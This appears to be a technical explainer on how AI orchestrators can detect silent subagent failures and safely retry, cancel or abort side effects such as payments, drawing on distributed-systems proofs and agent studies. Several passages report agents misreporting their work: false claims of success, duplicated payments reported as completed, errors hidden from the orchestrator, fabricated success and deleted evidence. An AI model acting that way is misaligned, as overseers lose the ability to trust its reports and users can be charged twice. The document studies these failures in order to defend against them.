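# Retry, Compensate or Halt: What an AI Orchestrator Should Do When a Subagent Fails Silently

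## The problem of a subagent whose work cannot be confirmed

In many AI systems, an agent called the orchestrator now splits a job into subtasks, hands them to other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. Each subagent carries out its subtask in its own context (the text its model works from) and then reports back. If the report never arrives or cannot be trusted, the orchestrator must choose its next step without knowing what the subagent has already done.

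Suppose an orchestrator tells a subagent to pay a $200 supplier invoice and email a receipt. After 60 seconds it has no reply.

Neither agent touches the bank directly. A language model acts by writing a tool call, a structured text request such as an instruction to pay a given sum to a given account. The harness, the software around the model, runs the call, enforces the time limit and returns the answer. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* lists handling errors and timeouts among the harness's jobs. The payment and the email are side effects, meaning changes outside the agent. A model can replace a bad draft, but a payment stands until somebody offsets it with a second transaction.

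### What may lie behind the silence

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studies this situation using a set of simulated services called Limbo, and distinguishes five possible outcomes of an unconfirmed request. In the invoice case, the payment service may never have executed the payment, perhaps because the subagent crashed before calling it. The service may have paid, but the network lost the reply. The request may still be in flight, in which case the payment will go through after the orchestrator has stopped waiting (a late commit). The job may be partly done, with the supplier paid but the receipt not yet emailed. Or the supplier may have been paid twice because the network delivered one request twice.

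The table shows what happens to the supplier's $200 in each case, assuming that a new payment request succeeds, that the service cannot recognise a repeated request, and that it refuses a refund when it finds no payment to reverse.

| Hidden outcome | Orchestrator does nothing more | Orchestrator sends the job again | Orchestrator requests one refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never executed | $0, no receipt | $200 | $0, no receipt |
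| Executed, reply lost | $200 | $400 | $0 |
| Still in flight | $200, late | $400 | $200 if the refund request arrives before the payment, otherwise $0 |
| Partly executed | $200, no receipt | $400 | $0, no receipt |
| Executed twice | $400 | $600 | $200 |

The intended result is $200 and one receipt. Every column has that result in some rows but not in others, so the orchestrator needs to know which row it is in, and it cannot tell from a timeout. Li calls two outcomes observation-equivalent when the caller is equally likely to get the same response under both, and every query made before the effect becomes visible returns the same result. After a timeout, a payment that never happened, one whose reply was lost and one still in flight are observation-equivalent.

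Li also checked whether agents could tell if a timed-out action had taken effect. In pairs of simulated worlds that differed only in whether it had, an agent's next move was the same 87% of the time. Two runs of the same world agreed 82% of the time, so the difference between the paired worlds had no visible influence on what the agents did.

A job that stopped halfway can produce the same timeout. Double delivery is even harder to spot because in Limbo the caller receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to check.

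A missing reply is weaker evidence of failure than a refusal. If a bank answers that the account number is invalid, no money has moved. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for infrastructure that connects agents, requires software to distinguish "no response received" from "explicit failure received", because a network timeout means only that the result is unknown. This state is usually called an ambiguous outcome. Some error messages also leave the outcome ambiguous, such as a general server error (HTTP 500) that the service returns after it has already done the work.

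### Four kinds of silent failure

A silent failure produces no error signal. The most obvious sign is a missing reply, but that is hard to interpret. According to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's documentation for a toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, a subagent runs in the background by default and its report arrives in a later turn, so a healthy subagent also sends no reply for a while. A subagent may also be active without making progress. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) describes an agent on a commercial software-building platform that made the same tool call 54 times in eleven minutes, until a person killed the run. Every call returned success, so no alarm based on error rates could have gone off. Distributed systems use failure detectors, components that flag processes that may have failed, but these can be wrong.

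Sometimes a subagent does reply, but its reply is false. For example, it reports an invoice paid when the payment service has no record of the payment. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents falsely claim success on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs where the final state of a database shows what happened. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed, and about 6% of all runs ended in a false claim of success. The agent's closing message claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but in only 3% of failed telecom runs, where a simulated customer could check the state independently. This suggests that an independent check helps, but the evidence comes from a single domain, and Advani asks for more before drawing a causal conclusion.

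Advani found a higher share, 75.8%, among failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, but counted only agents that sometimes admitted failure and runs with an explicit verdict. The models were of the GPT-4 generation. Newer agents still misreport their work. In Li's tests, which used models current in September 2026, agents that had duplicated a side effect reported the task as completed 90% of the time. In the invoice example, an agent can truthfully report that it paid the supplier without mentioning that it paid twice.

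Subagents also sometimes encounter errors and don't report them. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) studied orchestrators that send subagents to look up facts on the web. In one case the orchestrator asked for a growth figure from the World Bank's site. The subagent could not open the page because of the site's robots policy, but didn't say so in its answer, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked for the same reason. Similarly, a subagent handling an invoice might have its payment call time out and report only that the receipt was sent.

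The last kind is a result that looks fine but is useless. For example, the subagent might pay an invoice of the right amount from the wrong supplier, or email a receipt without the invoice number. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a range of multi-agent systems repeatedly and classed 75.17% of the failures as silent, meaning that the run finished without a system error and the fault was found only when somebody inspected the output. Missing or underspecified content was the largest category. The models were mostly small and are now dated, so the exact share matters less than the pattern. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reports a similar pattern in eight weeks of failures in one production system. The system had thousands of automated tests, but the best detector was a human reading the output.

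Different kinds of silent failure call for different checks. A query to the payment service can expose a false claim of payment, but it won't reveal that the subagent paid the wrong invoice unless it also compares the details. An error that never reached the orchestrator may be recorded only in the subagent's own log.

### The second gap

A single agent that pays an invoice already faces a gap between what the service did and what its response shows. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calls the first the effect channel and the second the response channel. An action *a* takes the world from state *S* to state *S′*, and the agent receives a response *r*. A tool is atomic if *r* faithfully encodes the change from *S* to *S′*. Real tools often are not atomic, because networks time out after the request has gone, databases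 take a while to show new entries, and a compound action may apply only some of its changes.

Delegation adds a step after *r*. The subagent reads the response and writes a message, *m*, and the orchestrator sees only *m*. The products are designed to work this way. In Anthropic's toolkit, tool calls and their results stay inside the subagent, and only its final message returns to the parent. This lets a subagent read dozens of files without filling up the orchestrator's context. For a side effect such as a payment, though, it also means the orchestrator doesn't receive the bank's actual answer. Even when *r* is a perfect record of the payment, *m* may omit or misstate details.

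Information is also lost when the orchestrator delegates work. A new subagent normally starts with a fresh context, and the parent passes it only the text of its instruction. If the orchestrator replaces the silent subagent, the replacement has no record of any payment request the first one sent or its reference number, unless the orchestrator had those details and included them in the instruction. The bank may therefore treat the second attempt as an unrelated new payment.

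Stojanovska and colleagues give a rough idea of how much accuracy suffers when error details are lost. When a page visit failed with a "forbidden" error, single agents still answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% when an orchestrator had to delegate every question. Lost error messages probably do not account for the whole difference, since delegation also did worse in general on recent facts (66% against 75% on average), partly because orchestrators garbled the questions they passed on. The tasks were also lookups, where asking again takes time and money but harms nobody.

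### The choices, and the two ways to be wrong

The orchestrator can retry by issuing the action again. It can compensate by issuing a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as a refund after a charge. (A long job whose steps each have a compensation is called a saga.) Or it can halt, issuing no new actions and leaving the unresolved ones on record, usually for a person to settle.

The orchestrator can look for evidence before committing to any of these. A read-back is a query made after the action, here a request for the list of recent payments. It helps most when the list is up to date. If the list runs 30 seconds behind, a query at second 70 shows only payments that went through by second 40. Waiting gives the list time to catch up and a pending request time to go through, but the orchestrator has to know how long to wait. Li's standard late commit takes effect 90 seconds after the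 request. An orchestrator that gave up at 60 seconds, read an accurate and empty list, and paid again at 65 would have paid twice by the time the first request went through. Asking a person who can see the bank's own records may settle the question, but it takes longer.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that these moves interfere with one another. Waiting on one uncertain step can use up the time another step needed. A compensation is itself a request to a service, so it can time out too, leaving two ambiguous outcomes to resolve. The person may not answer before the invoice falls due.

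After a silent failure, retrying risks a duplicate, which is an effect that happens more often than intended, while not retrying risks an omission, which is an intended effect that never happens. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), which tests how models decide after a timeout, scores both errors because either score alone is easy to game. An agent that never retries produces no duplicates but leaves suppliers unpaid. Counting only correct final results would reward a reckless retry that happened to work. The paper considers a read-back that finds nothing, which can mean that the action never ran, that it is still running, or that it finished but the list has not yet updated. An unprotected retry duplicates the effect in the last two situations, and leaving the matter unresolved causes an omission in the first. The benchmark weights the three situations equally for scoring, so these counts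 don't measure how often each arises in practice.

Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it, because the customer was still charged. Someone who cares only about the final balance would consider the error repaired.

Engineers use three terms for how many times a system guarantees an action will take effect. At-most-once means once or not at all. At-least-once means one or more times, typically because the caller repeats the request until it receives an acknowledgement. Exactly-once means one time, however many messages are sent. Simply retrying therefore risks duplicates, and never retrying risks omissions. Getting exactly one effect generally requires help from the service, such as support for an idempotency key, an identifier attached to a request so that the service performs requests with the same key at most once.

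The evidence on how to choose comes in several kinds. Proofs establish what no orchestrator can achieve, however capable its model, but only under stated assumptions about the network and the service. Experiments that inject faults into simulated services have a true record of every effect, so they can measure how often a given agent or recovery program duplicates or omits effects, but not how often such faults occur in ordinary business. Incident records come from real work, but the 147 incidents that Shaikh and colleagues analysed come from a single platform, and the team that built it also diagnosed them. Documentation shows what a vendor promises. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) finds no controlled result showing that any one idempotency design makes agents reliable across different kinds of work.

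## What proofs show about detecting failure and stopping a subagent

The Two Generals problem, a puzzle from the 1970s also called the coordinated attack problem, shows why an orchestrator that gets no reply cannot guarantee certainty by exchanging more queries and confirmations, or even confirmations of confirmations, on a network that loses messages.

### Two generals and a lossy channel

Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Their generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. A doesn't know the message arrived, so A will not attack until General B acknowledges it. B knows that A is waiting for the acknowledgement, so B will not attack without knowing that it arrived. A must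 therefore send another message to confirm, and again A doesn't know whether it arrived.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, prove by induction on the number of messages that arrive before the attack that no finite number is enough to coordinate it. If none arrives, B has never heard of the plan, so zero messages are not enough. Now suppose that *k* messages are not enough but that some protocol succeeds with *k* + 1. The sender of the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived. Since the protocol guarantees that both generals attack if either does, the receiver must attack even if the last message never arrives. Then *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. The result holds even if every message arrives, because each general has to allow for what might have happened.

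The invoice case has the same structure if the orchestrator wants its ledger to show the payment by 5 p.m. if and only if the bank has made it by then. No protocol can guarantee this on a lossy network, except a useless one in which the bank never pays.

The orchestrator can still learn that the money has moved if the bank's receipt arrives. Halpern and Moses describe knowledge in levels, and each delivered message adds at most one. With the receipt, the orchestrator knows that the bank has paid, but the bank doesn't yet know that the orchestrator knows. The first level is usually enough for paying an invoice, but the orchestrator has no guarantee that the receipt will arrive.

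Repeating a status query also makes an answer more likely. If the network independently loses 10% of messages, a query and its answer both get through 81% of the time, and three attempts all fail about 0.7% of the time. Real outages tend to block all three attempts together, so the actual failure rate would be higher.

### Dead or merely slow

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) found an obstacle to consensus that remains even when the network loses no messages. In consensus, each of several processes starts with a 0 or a 1, and all the processes that keep working must settle on the same value. Both values must be possible outcomes, which rules out always choosing 0. A common practical case is a transaction spread over several databases, which must all keep its results or all discard them.

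Their theorem is that no protocol can guarantee a decision if even one process may stop without warning. It rests on these assumptions:

- Every message arrives intact and exactly once, but possibly after a very long delay and out of order.
- Processes may run at any speed and have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use timeouts.
- No process can detect that another has died.
- Each process is deterministic, meaning that its state and the message it receives fix its next step.

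In the proof, a state of the system is bivalent if both decisions are still reachable from it. Some starting state must be bivalent. If none were, there would be two starting states that differ in only one process's input but lead to different decisions. If that process stops at the outset, the other processes have the same inputs in both states, so they reach the same decision in both, which is a contradiction. The second half of the proof shows that from any bivalent state, and for any message waiting for delivery, some order of events delivers that message and leaves the system bivalent. Repeating this forever delivers every message without ever producing a decision.

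Such an endless run may be unlikely, and Fischer and colleagues say that consensus may still be solvable in practice. A protocol can still avoid *wrong* decisions. The theorem also doesn't rule out protocols that make assumptions about timing, or that use randomness and terminate with probability 1. Their paper gives a protocol that works if a majority of processes are alive at the start and none dies later. Harvard's course notes *Failure detectors* describe the two main ways around the theorem as extra sources of information. One is randomness, and the other is a failure detector, which in most systems is a stand-in for time.

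A lone orchestrator can give up on a subagent without consensus, but it would need consensus if several copies of the orchestrator had to agree on who takes over the job. The result's assumption about death applies to every orchestrator. When delays have no upper limit, an orchestrator can't tell a dead subagent from a slow one by how long it has been silent.

### Detectors that may be wrong

Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, worked out how much information about crashes is enough to make consensus possible again. In their model, each process has a local detector that lists the processes it suspects have crashed. The detector may add a healthy process by mistake and remove it later, and two detectors may disagree. Completeness requires the detectors to catch real crashes, and accuracy limits their false alarms.

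| Property | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every working process eventually suspects every crashed process for good | At least one working process eventually suspects each crashed process for good |
| Accuracy | No process comes under suspicion before it crashes | At least one working process never comes under suspicion |
| Eventual accuracy | After some time, working processes stop suspecting one another | After some time, no working process suspects one particular working process |

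Neither property is much use alone, because a detector can achieve perfect completeness by suspecting every process, or perfect accuracy by suspecting none. Combining the two forms of completeness with the four forms of accuracy gives eight classes of detector. These reduce to four, because processes can turn weak completeness into strong completeness by broadcasting their lists of suspects.

An eventually strong detector combines strong completeness with the weak form of eventual accuracy. It may suspect every process at some point and keep making mistakes about most of them forever. Chandra and Toueg show that it is still enough for consensus if more than half of the processes keep working. Their protocol runs in rounds, each with a different coordinator. The coordinator collects current proposals from a majority, picks the one adopted most recently, and sends it to everyone. Each process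 either adopts the proposal or, if it suspects the coordinator, refuses it. Once a majority has adopted a proposal, that proposal is locked. Any later coordinator also collects proposals from a majority, and any two majorities share at least one member, so the later coordinator receives the locked proposal and sends it on.

Completeness keeps the protocol from waiting forever for a crashed coordinator. Eventual accuracy ensures that the turn eventually passes to a coordinator that no process suspects, and that round succeeds. The majority is also necessary. Suppose four processes split into two pairs, and the network delays every message between the pairs. Each pair suspects the other of crashing. If two processes were enough to decide, one pair could choose 0 and the other 1 before the delayed messages arrived.

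In this protocol, a false suspicion of failure can delay a decision (a loss of liveness) but can never produce two conflicting decisions (a loss of safety). An orchestrator that pays the invoice again whenever it suspects a subagent has failed lacks this protection. If the subagent was only slow, the invoice is paid twice. The orchestrator's safety therefore depends on the accuracy of its failure detector, which nobody can guarantee without a limit on delays.

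### Heartbeats, timeouts and levels of suspicion

Most real detectors use heartbeats, short messages that a process sends at regular intervals to show it is running. Chandra and Toueg describe a simple version. If a heartbeat is late, the observer suspects that the sender has failed. If the heartbeat then arrives, the observer drops the suspicion and allows that sender more time in future. In many practical systems, the allowance eventually becomes long enough to prevent further false suspicions. But a subagent that exists for one job gives the observer little chance to learn how long to wait, so an orchestrator would have to carry over what it learned from earlier subagents on similar work.

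Some designs for AI agents have other agents confirm a suspected failure. In *PANDA* (2026), a decentralised architecture for multi-agent systems, an agent that gets no answer to a ping asks several others to ping the silent agent, and declares it dead only if they all fail. An agent that has heard nothing for a while asks its peers whether they still count it as alive. These checks correct false alarms caused by one bad connection, but they do little for a subagent that is too busy to answer anyone.

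A timeout on the whole job involves a harsher trade-off. In an invented example of 100 invoice jobs, the subagent replies after 20 seconds in 70 jobs, after 50 seconds in 20 and after 150 seconds in 8. In the other two it crashes and never replies.

| Timeout | Live subagents suspected | Share of suspects that have crashed | Wait before noticing a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 28 | 2 of 30 | 30 seconds |
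| 60 seconds | 8 | 2 of 10 | 60 seconds |
| 180 seconds | 0 | 2 of 2 | 180 seconds |

Suppose the orchestrator pays again after every timeout, the slow subagents all complete their payments, and the service cannot recognise a repeat. The 60-second timeout then causes at least eight double payments per hundred jobs and makes at most two missing payments, because a crashed subagent may already have paid. The 180-second timeout looks perfect only because the longest running time in the example is known. If one subagent in a thousand spends ten minutes waiting for an overloaded model provider, 180 seconds is also too short.

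The right timeout therefore depends on what it triggers. If it triggers only a status query, 30 seconds may be fine, since a false alarm does little more than waste one message. If it triggers a replacement that acts without checking, even three minutes may be too short.

Accrual failure detectors support this kind of graded response. Instead of declaring a process alive or dead, they attach a number to it, which Défago, Urbán and colleagues (2004), in *On Accrual Failure Detectors*, call a suspicion level. The best-known version comes from Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The φ Accrual Failure Detector*. Apache Pekko's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector*, an implementation for distributed software, computes the level as

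φ = −log₁₀(1 − F(*t*))

where *t* is the time since the last heartbeat and F is the cumulative distribution function of a normal distribution fitted to past intervals. F(*t*) is then the estimated share of intervals that are no longer than *t*. A φ of 1 means that, if the model is right, only 10% of heartbeats come this late or later. At φ = 2 the figure is 1%.

If heartbeats have arrived every 10 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, φ reaches 1.6 after 14 seconds of silence and 4.5 after 18. With a standard deviation of 5 seconds, φ is only 1.3 after 18 seconds. Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* describes this behaviour in the company's own data platform, which automatically waits longer before suspecting a member when the network is slow or unreliable. An orchestrator could send a query at a low φ, stop assigning new work at a higher one, and consider a replacement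 only at a very high one.

φ measures how unusual the silence is, not the probability that the subagent has died. The formula assumes that intervals are roughly normally distributed. That may be true of a timer in the harness, but probably not of the running time of an open-ended task, where a few jobs take far longer than the rest.

### A subagent that is alive and wrong

All of these detectors look for crashes. A subagent that reports a payment it never made is still running, answers pings, and sends heartbeats on time, so even a perfect crash detector would never flag it. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), which compares agent platforms with classical operating systems, argues that the classical detectors assume that processes fail by crashing and that an observer can see their health, and that neither assumption holds for agents. Its examples include plans that fail while the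 service returns a success code, and agents that fabricate success or delete evidence.

One response is to monitor more than whether a subagent is alive. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for status reports, has agents send heartbeats but treats being alive as only the first dimension of an agent's state, alongside others such as health and tasks. This helps when a subagent is stuck and honestly reports it, but cannot by itself expose a false status report.

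Another is to monitor progress. After incidents such as the loop of 54 successful calls, the platform that Shaikh and colleagues studied began stopping agents that made four identical tool calls or spent four turns without learning or changing anything. An earlier detector on the same platform measured progress on one class of failure by the name of the failing check, which stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none. It therefore flagged every model-driven repair of that class as stalled on the third round. In Chandra and Toueg's terms, it was complete but had no accuracy. One run fell from six working components out of six to three, although the leading component had gone from crashing to failing five tests and then two.

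In distributed-systems theory, a process with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including sending false messages or giving different observers conflicting information. Tolerating such faults requires replication. With unsigned messages, agreement in the presence of *f* Byzantine processes requires at least 3*f* + 1 processes in total, so tolerating one faulty process requires four. Three are too few because a correct process that receives two conflicting accounts cannot determine which of the other two processes is faulty.

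That model fits subagents awkwardly. The number of faulty replicas must stay below the limit, but four copies of one model that read the same misleading invoice may well make the same mistake. Two non-faulty subagents may also word a correct answer differently, so someone has to decide when two answers match. And four replicas with access to the bank could make four payments. To prevent this, they would have to vote on a proposed payment first, and the bank or a trusted gateway would have to refuse any request without enough votes.

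An orchestrator can usually find out whether a payment went through with less work by checking the bank's record than by running three more subagents. Replication makes more sense for judgements that no service can confirm, such as whether the invoice is genuine.

### Orphans

An orchestrator that suspects a subagent has failed may decide to stop the job, but the subagent may still be running. This problem is much older than AI agents. In a remote procedure call, a program on one machine asks another machine to run a procedure and waits for the result. If the caller crashes, the procedure can keep running with nobody to receive its result. Such a computation, called an orphan, wastes resources and may act on information that is no longer consistent. A subagent becomes an orphan when its orchestrator crashes or gives up on it.

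Nelson (1981), in *Remote Procedure Call*, is the source of the classic remedies, which have vivid names:

- **Extermination.** The caller keeps a record of where it has sent calls. After a crash it reads the record and tells each machine to kill whatever is still running. The code in *Remote Procedure Call* makes sure that the destination is on this list *before* each call begins, since a record written afterwards could miss the call that was under way when the caller crashed.
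- **Reincarnation.** After a restart, the caller announces a new numbered era, and other machines kill any work that belongs to its earlier ones. This works without a complete list of calls, but a machine that the announcement fails to reach carries on.
- **Expiration.** Each call gets a fixed amount of time and must ask for more if it needs it. A restarted caller waits for that period to pass, after which its old calls should have ended.

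*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends two of these almost unchanged. One is recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that is shutting down signals its subagents to do the same. The other is a time limit after which orphaned agents shut themselves down. A third control caps the number of subagents running at once and the resources they use, which limits the damage if the other two fail.

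Expiration looks like the most dependable way for an orchestrator to stop a subagent it has lost contact with, because no message has to get through. It needs a working clock and a harness that enforces the time limit, since the model may ignore an instruction to stop. Expiration also doesn't cancel requests the subagent has already sent. If a subagent with a 60-second limit sends a payment request at second 59 and the bank takes 90 seconds to act, the money moves about a minute and a half after the subagent has ended.

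### Why cancellation can come too late

Cancellation has the same difficulty. In the timeouts that Mansoor and colleagues describe, the request has already gone out, and a cancellation is just another message. If it arrives before the request, the service finds nothing to cancel and, unless it keeps a record of the cancellation, later carries out the payment. If it arrives while the payment is being processed, the result depends on how the service is built. If it arrives after the money has moved, only a refund can get the money back.

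Closing the connection or killing the subagent does even less, since neither necessarily tells the bank anything.

A service can make cancellation reliable by acting on whichever arrives first for a given request number, "execute" or "cancel", and remembering the result. If the cancellation arrives first, the service blocks the payment; otherwise, it replies that the payment has gone through. The network may lose that reply, but the caller can safely resend the cancellation. If a service doesn't guarantee this behavior, an orchestrator should treat the outcome of a cancelled payment as ambiguous until it has better evidence.

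### Making a false suspicion harmless

Chandra and Toueg contrast their approach with Isis, an older toolkit for distributed systems. When Isis wrongly suspected a healthy process, it removed that process from all its groups. This in effect forced the process to crash, so applications never saw a false suspicion. Because each mistake eliminated a working process, Isis needed timeouts of more than 10 seconds to keep mistakes rare.

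Leases and fencing apply a similar idea to the right to act. A lease gives a worker permission to act for a limited time. If the worker falls silent, the orchestrator waits for the lease to expire and then gives a new one to a replacement. A lease alone is not safe, because the old worker can check that its lease is valid, stall for a minute during a slow model call, and then send a payment after the lease has expired.

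Fencing closes this gap by having the *service* check who may act. Every new lease comes with a higher number, called a fencing token, and each request carries its sender's token. The service records the highest token it has received and rejects any request with a lower one. If the first subagent holds token 33 and its replacement holds 34, the service rejects late requests with token 33 once it has received 34, whether the first subagent was dead, slow or healthy.

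There is a catch in the words "has seen". If the orchestrator issues token 34 but the service hasn't heard of it yet, a request with token 33 still goes through. The replacement might then pay as well. It also might pay an invoice that the first subagent had paid before anyone suspected it. A safe takeover has to go in this order:

1. The replacement registers token 34 with the payment service, without paying anything.
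2. It waits for the service to confirm, so that no new request under token 33 can succeed.
3. It checks whether the invoice has been paid.
4. It pays, using token 34, only if the answer is no.

Checking alone cannot prevent duplicates, because a request may take effect after the check. The fence makes the check conclusive by blocking late requests. If the replacement's own payment times out, the orchestrator can issue token 35 and repeat the steps. This argument holds only if the service compares the token and makes the payment as one indivisible step, and if the check in step 3 includes every payment the service accepted earlier, even one still waiting in an internal queue.

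*HearthNet* (2026), a system for coordinating agents in a smart home, uses several of these mechanisms. Its root agent marks a manager agent as unresponsive after two missed heartbeat intervals, then uses a log to sort the manager's tasks into confirmed, in-flight and blocked. It reissues an in-flight task only if another live manager has the required capability and can get a new lease. Otherwise the task goes to a retry queue or a human operator. If the old manager comes back and issues a command with an expired lease or an outdated view of the home, the root agent rejects it.

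This protects against stale commands as long as every command passes through the root agent. It does not show whether an in-flight task had already taken effect before the manager went silent. That may matter little in a home, where switching off a lamp twice is harmless, but a payment system following the same rule could pay an invoice twice.

An ordinary bank or email service may not accept fencing tokens. The operator can put a gateway in front of it that holds the only credentials and checks each token before forwarding a request. That stops a replaced subagent from sending anything new, but the gateway cannot recall a request it has already forwarded.

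### The steps of a safe abort

An abort counts as safe here if the abandoned job can't start any more side effects after the abort is complete, and if every effect that might still happen is on record. A safe abort doesn't have to resolve every ambiguous outcome, since the Two Generals argument shows that no procedure can guarantee this by a deadline. To prepare for an abort, the orchestrator must save a record of each subagent before launching it and of each side effect before requesting it. The abort itself takes five steps.

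1. **Stop new work.** The orchestrator and its harness stop launching subagents and issuing side effects. If cancellation came first, a new subagent could start after the orchestrator had drawn up its list of those to cancel.
2. **Cancel the children.** The orchestrator tells each subagent to stop launching work, to cancel its own subagents, and to report what it has already sent. It waits for a limited time only. A dead subagent will never answer, and an abort that waits for it will never finish.
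3. **Fence late writes.** Services or gateways stop accepting the old tokens. This comes after the request to cancel so that cooperative subagents have a chance to finish a half-done operation, but it doesn't depend on their cooperation.
4. **Record uncertain operations.** With the fence in place, the orchestrator queries the services and marks each operation as done, not done or unknown. For an unknown operation it saves the request's reference number, amount and recipient, the time of sending, the evidence so far, and the latest time at which the effect could still appear, if the service states one.
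5. **Hand over.** A named person or a recovery program takes responsibility for the unknown operations. The orchestrator keeps the record until the new owner confirms receipt.

In the invoice example, the gateway may have forwarded the payment ten seconds before the fence took effect. The recent-payments list is empty, but the bank can take 90 seconds to act. The record should therefore list the payment's status as unknown and include a time to check again. Writing "cancelled" could lead the next person to pay again.

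Any step can fail if a service doesn't support it. If nothing can fence the email server, the orchestrator has to add every unconfirmed email to the list in step 4. The orchestrator may also crash partway through the abort. PANDA suggests saving the plan and its progress with a peer so that another orchestrator can continue from there. The new orchestrator should use a higher token in case the first is still running.

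### What these proofs cannot show

None of these results shows how often problems occur. An impossibility proof needs only one bad run, which might happen daily or never. The positive results depend on conditions that no process in the system can confirm at the time. Chandra and Toueg note that processes cannot tell at any given moment whether some working process will go unsuspected from then on.

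The proofs also assume that working processes follow the protocol. Harness code can enforce a token check, but a language model told to stop may misread the instructions or find another tool that does the same thing. Halpern and Moses use "know" in a technical sense, in which a process knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that looks the same to it. Knowledge in this sense is the most an orchestrator could correctly conclude from its evidence. An actual model may miss a conclusion that the evidence supports or state one that the evidence doesn't support, and only experiments can show how often.

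A protocol can ensure that one authorised worker pays an invoice without establishing that anyone should have paid it. If the orchestrator chose the wrong supplier, a correctly fenced payment still goes to the wrong account.

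## What proofs show about repeating an action safely

Fencing stops a replaced subagent from sending anything new, but the invoice may still be unpaid. If it is, someone has to send the payment request again. Whether that is safe depends on how the bank handles a duplicate request. Engineers first had to settle this question for remote procedure calls.

### What a remote call guarantees

Birrell and Nelson's *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (1984) describes a system they built at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The system guarantees that if a call returns, the procedure on the other machine has run exactly once, and that if the call ends in an error, the procedure has run at most once. After an error, the caller doesn't learn whether the procedure ran.

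The calling machine repeats each request until it gets an acknowledgement, so the receiving machine routinely gets duplicates. Every request therefore carries an identifier made of the calling machine, the process on that machine, and a sequence number that only goes up. The receiving machine keeps a table of the last number from each process and discards any request whose number isn't higher. One number per process is enough because a process makes only one call at a time. A clock-based identifier also marks each restart of the calling machine. Without it, if the calling machine began counting again from 1, the receiving machine would discard its new calls as old ones.

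Oracle's *ONC+ RPC Developer's Guide* (2014) describes a remote-call system with a weaker guarantee, at-least-once semantics. It relies on remote procedures being idempotent, meaning that running one twice has the same effect as running it once.

Birrell and Nelson's guarantee covers a single call. If that call ends in an error and the program tries again, the second attempt gets a new sequence number, so the receiving machine runs it as new work. The table removes duplicates that the network code creates, but not those that the caller creates by retrying.

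### Why the endpoints have to remove duplicates

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, explain why no improvement to the network would let it catch every duplicate request. A network can recognise two copies of one message, but when an application gives up waiting and repeats its request, the network receives two different messages and has no reason to drop either. Their example is a person who gets no response from a remote computer and starts a second login. Only the application has the information that both logins serve the same purpose.

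"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" generalises this into the end-to-end argument: some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a connection. Lower layers can make failures rarer, which may improve performance, but the ends still need their own check. At MIT, programmers relied on a network that verified a checksum on every hop between gateways. One gateway had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once per million bytes while copying data inside the machine, where no checksum applied. The fault corrupted operating-system source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

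The same reasoning applies to acknowledgements. A network can confirm that a message reached the target machine, but the sender needs confirmation of whether the machine acted on it. Only the target application can provide this, in a reply that Saltzer and colleagues phrase as "I did it" or "I didn't."

They also warn that finding the right ends takes care. In the invoice case, one end is the bank. The other is the orchestrator, which decided that this invoice needed one payment and so can tell when two subagents have received the same job. A subagent can't be that end because it may fail and be replaced, and neither it nor its replacement can tell that both received the same job. If the orchestrator itself might restart with no saved state, the other end is instead the invoice or the person who asked for it to be paid.

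### The dispute over exactly-once delivery

Software engineers have long disagreed about whether exactly-once delivery is possible. In Brave New Geek's *You Cannot Have Exactly-Once Delivery* (2015), the engineer Tyler Treat says it is not. He bases part of his case on the Two Generals problem and the Fischer, Lynch and Paterson theorem. His more practical argument is about when a receiver acknowledges a request. If a payment service acknowledges first and then crashes before paying, the payment never happens, because the sender has no reason to ask again. If the service pays first and crashes before acknowledging, the sender asks again and the supplier is paid twice, for a total of $400. Treat concludes that engineers can only fake exactly-once delivery, by making messages harmless to repeat or by filtering out duplicates.

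A filter can fail in the same way. According to a book chapter from the technical publisher Manning, recording requests at the receiver isn't enough for exactly-once behaviour if the receiver can crash, whether it writes the record before or after doing the work. The record and the effect have to form one indivisible step, so that a crash leaves both or neither. A bank can arrange this if both are entries in the same database. This is harder for an email server, because a database transaction can't take back a message already sent to another company's server.

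Kafka, a widely used system for passing streams of messages between programs, added a similar feature in 2017. *Exactly-Once Semantics Are Possible* (2017), from Confluent, a company that develops Kafka, describes how it works. Each batch of messages carries a sequence number, which Kafka's servers store with the data, so a server that takes over from a failed one can still recognise a repeat. Transactions let a program save its results, its internal state and its position in the input together. If the program crashes halfway, its replacement starts from the last saved position, and programs that read only completed transactions never receive the half-finished work.

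Confluent calls the result "exactly-once delivery", but the guarantee it describes is narrower. It depends partly on the program, which will receive the same messages again if it moves its reading position backwards. The guarantee also covers only effects inside Kafka. If a program calls a remote service while handling a message, that call may take effect more than once.

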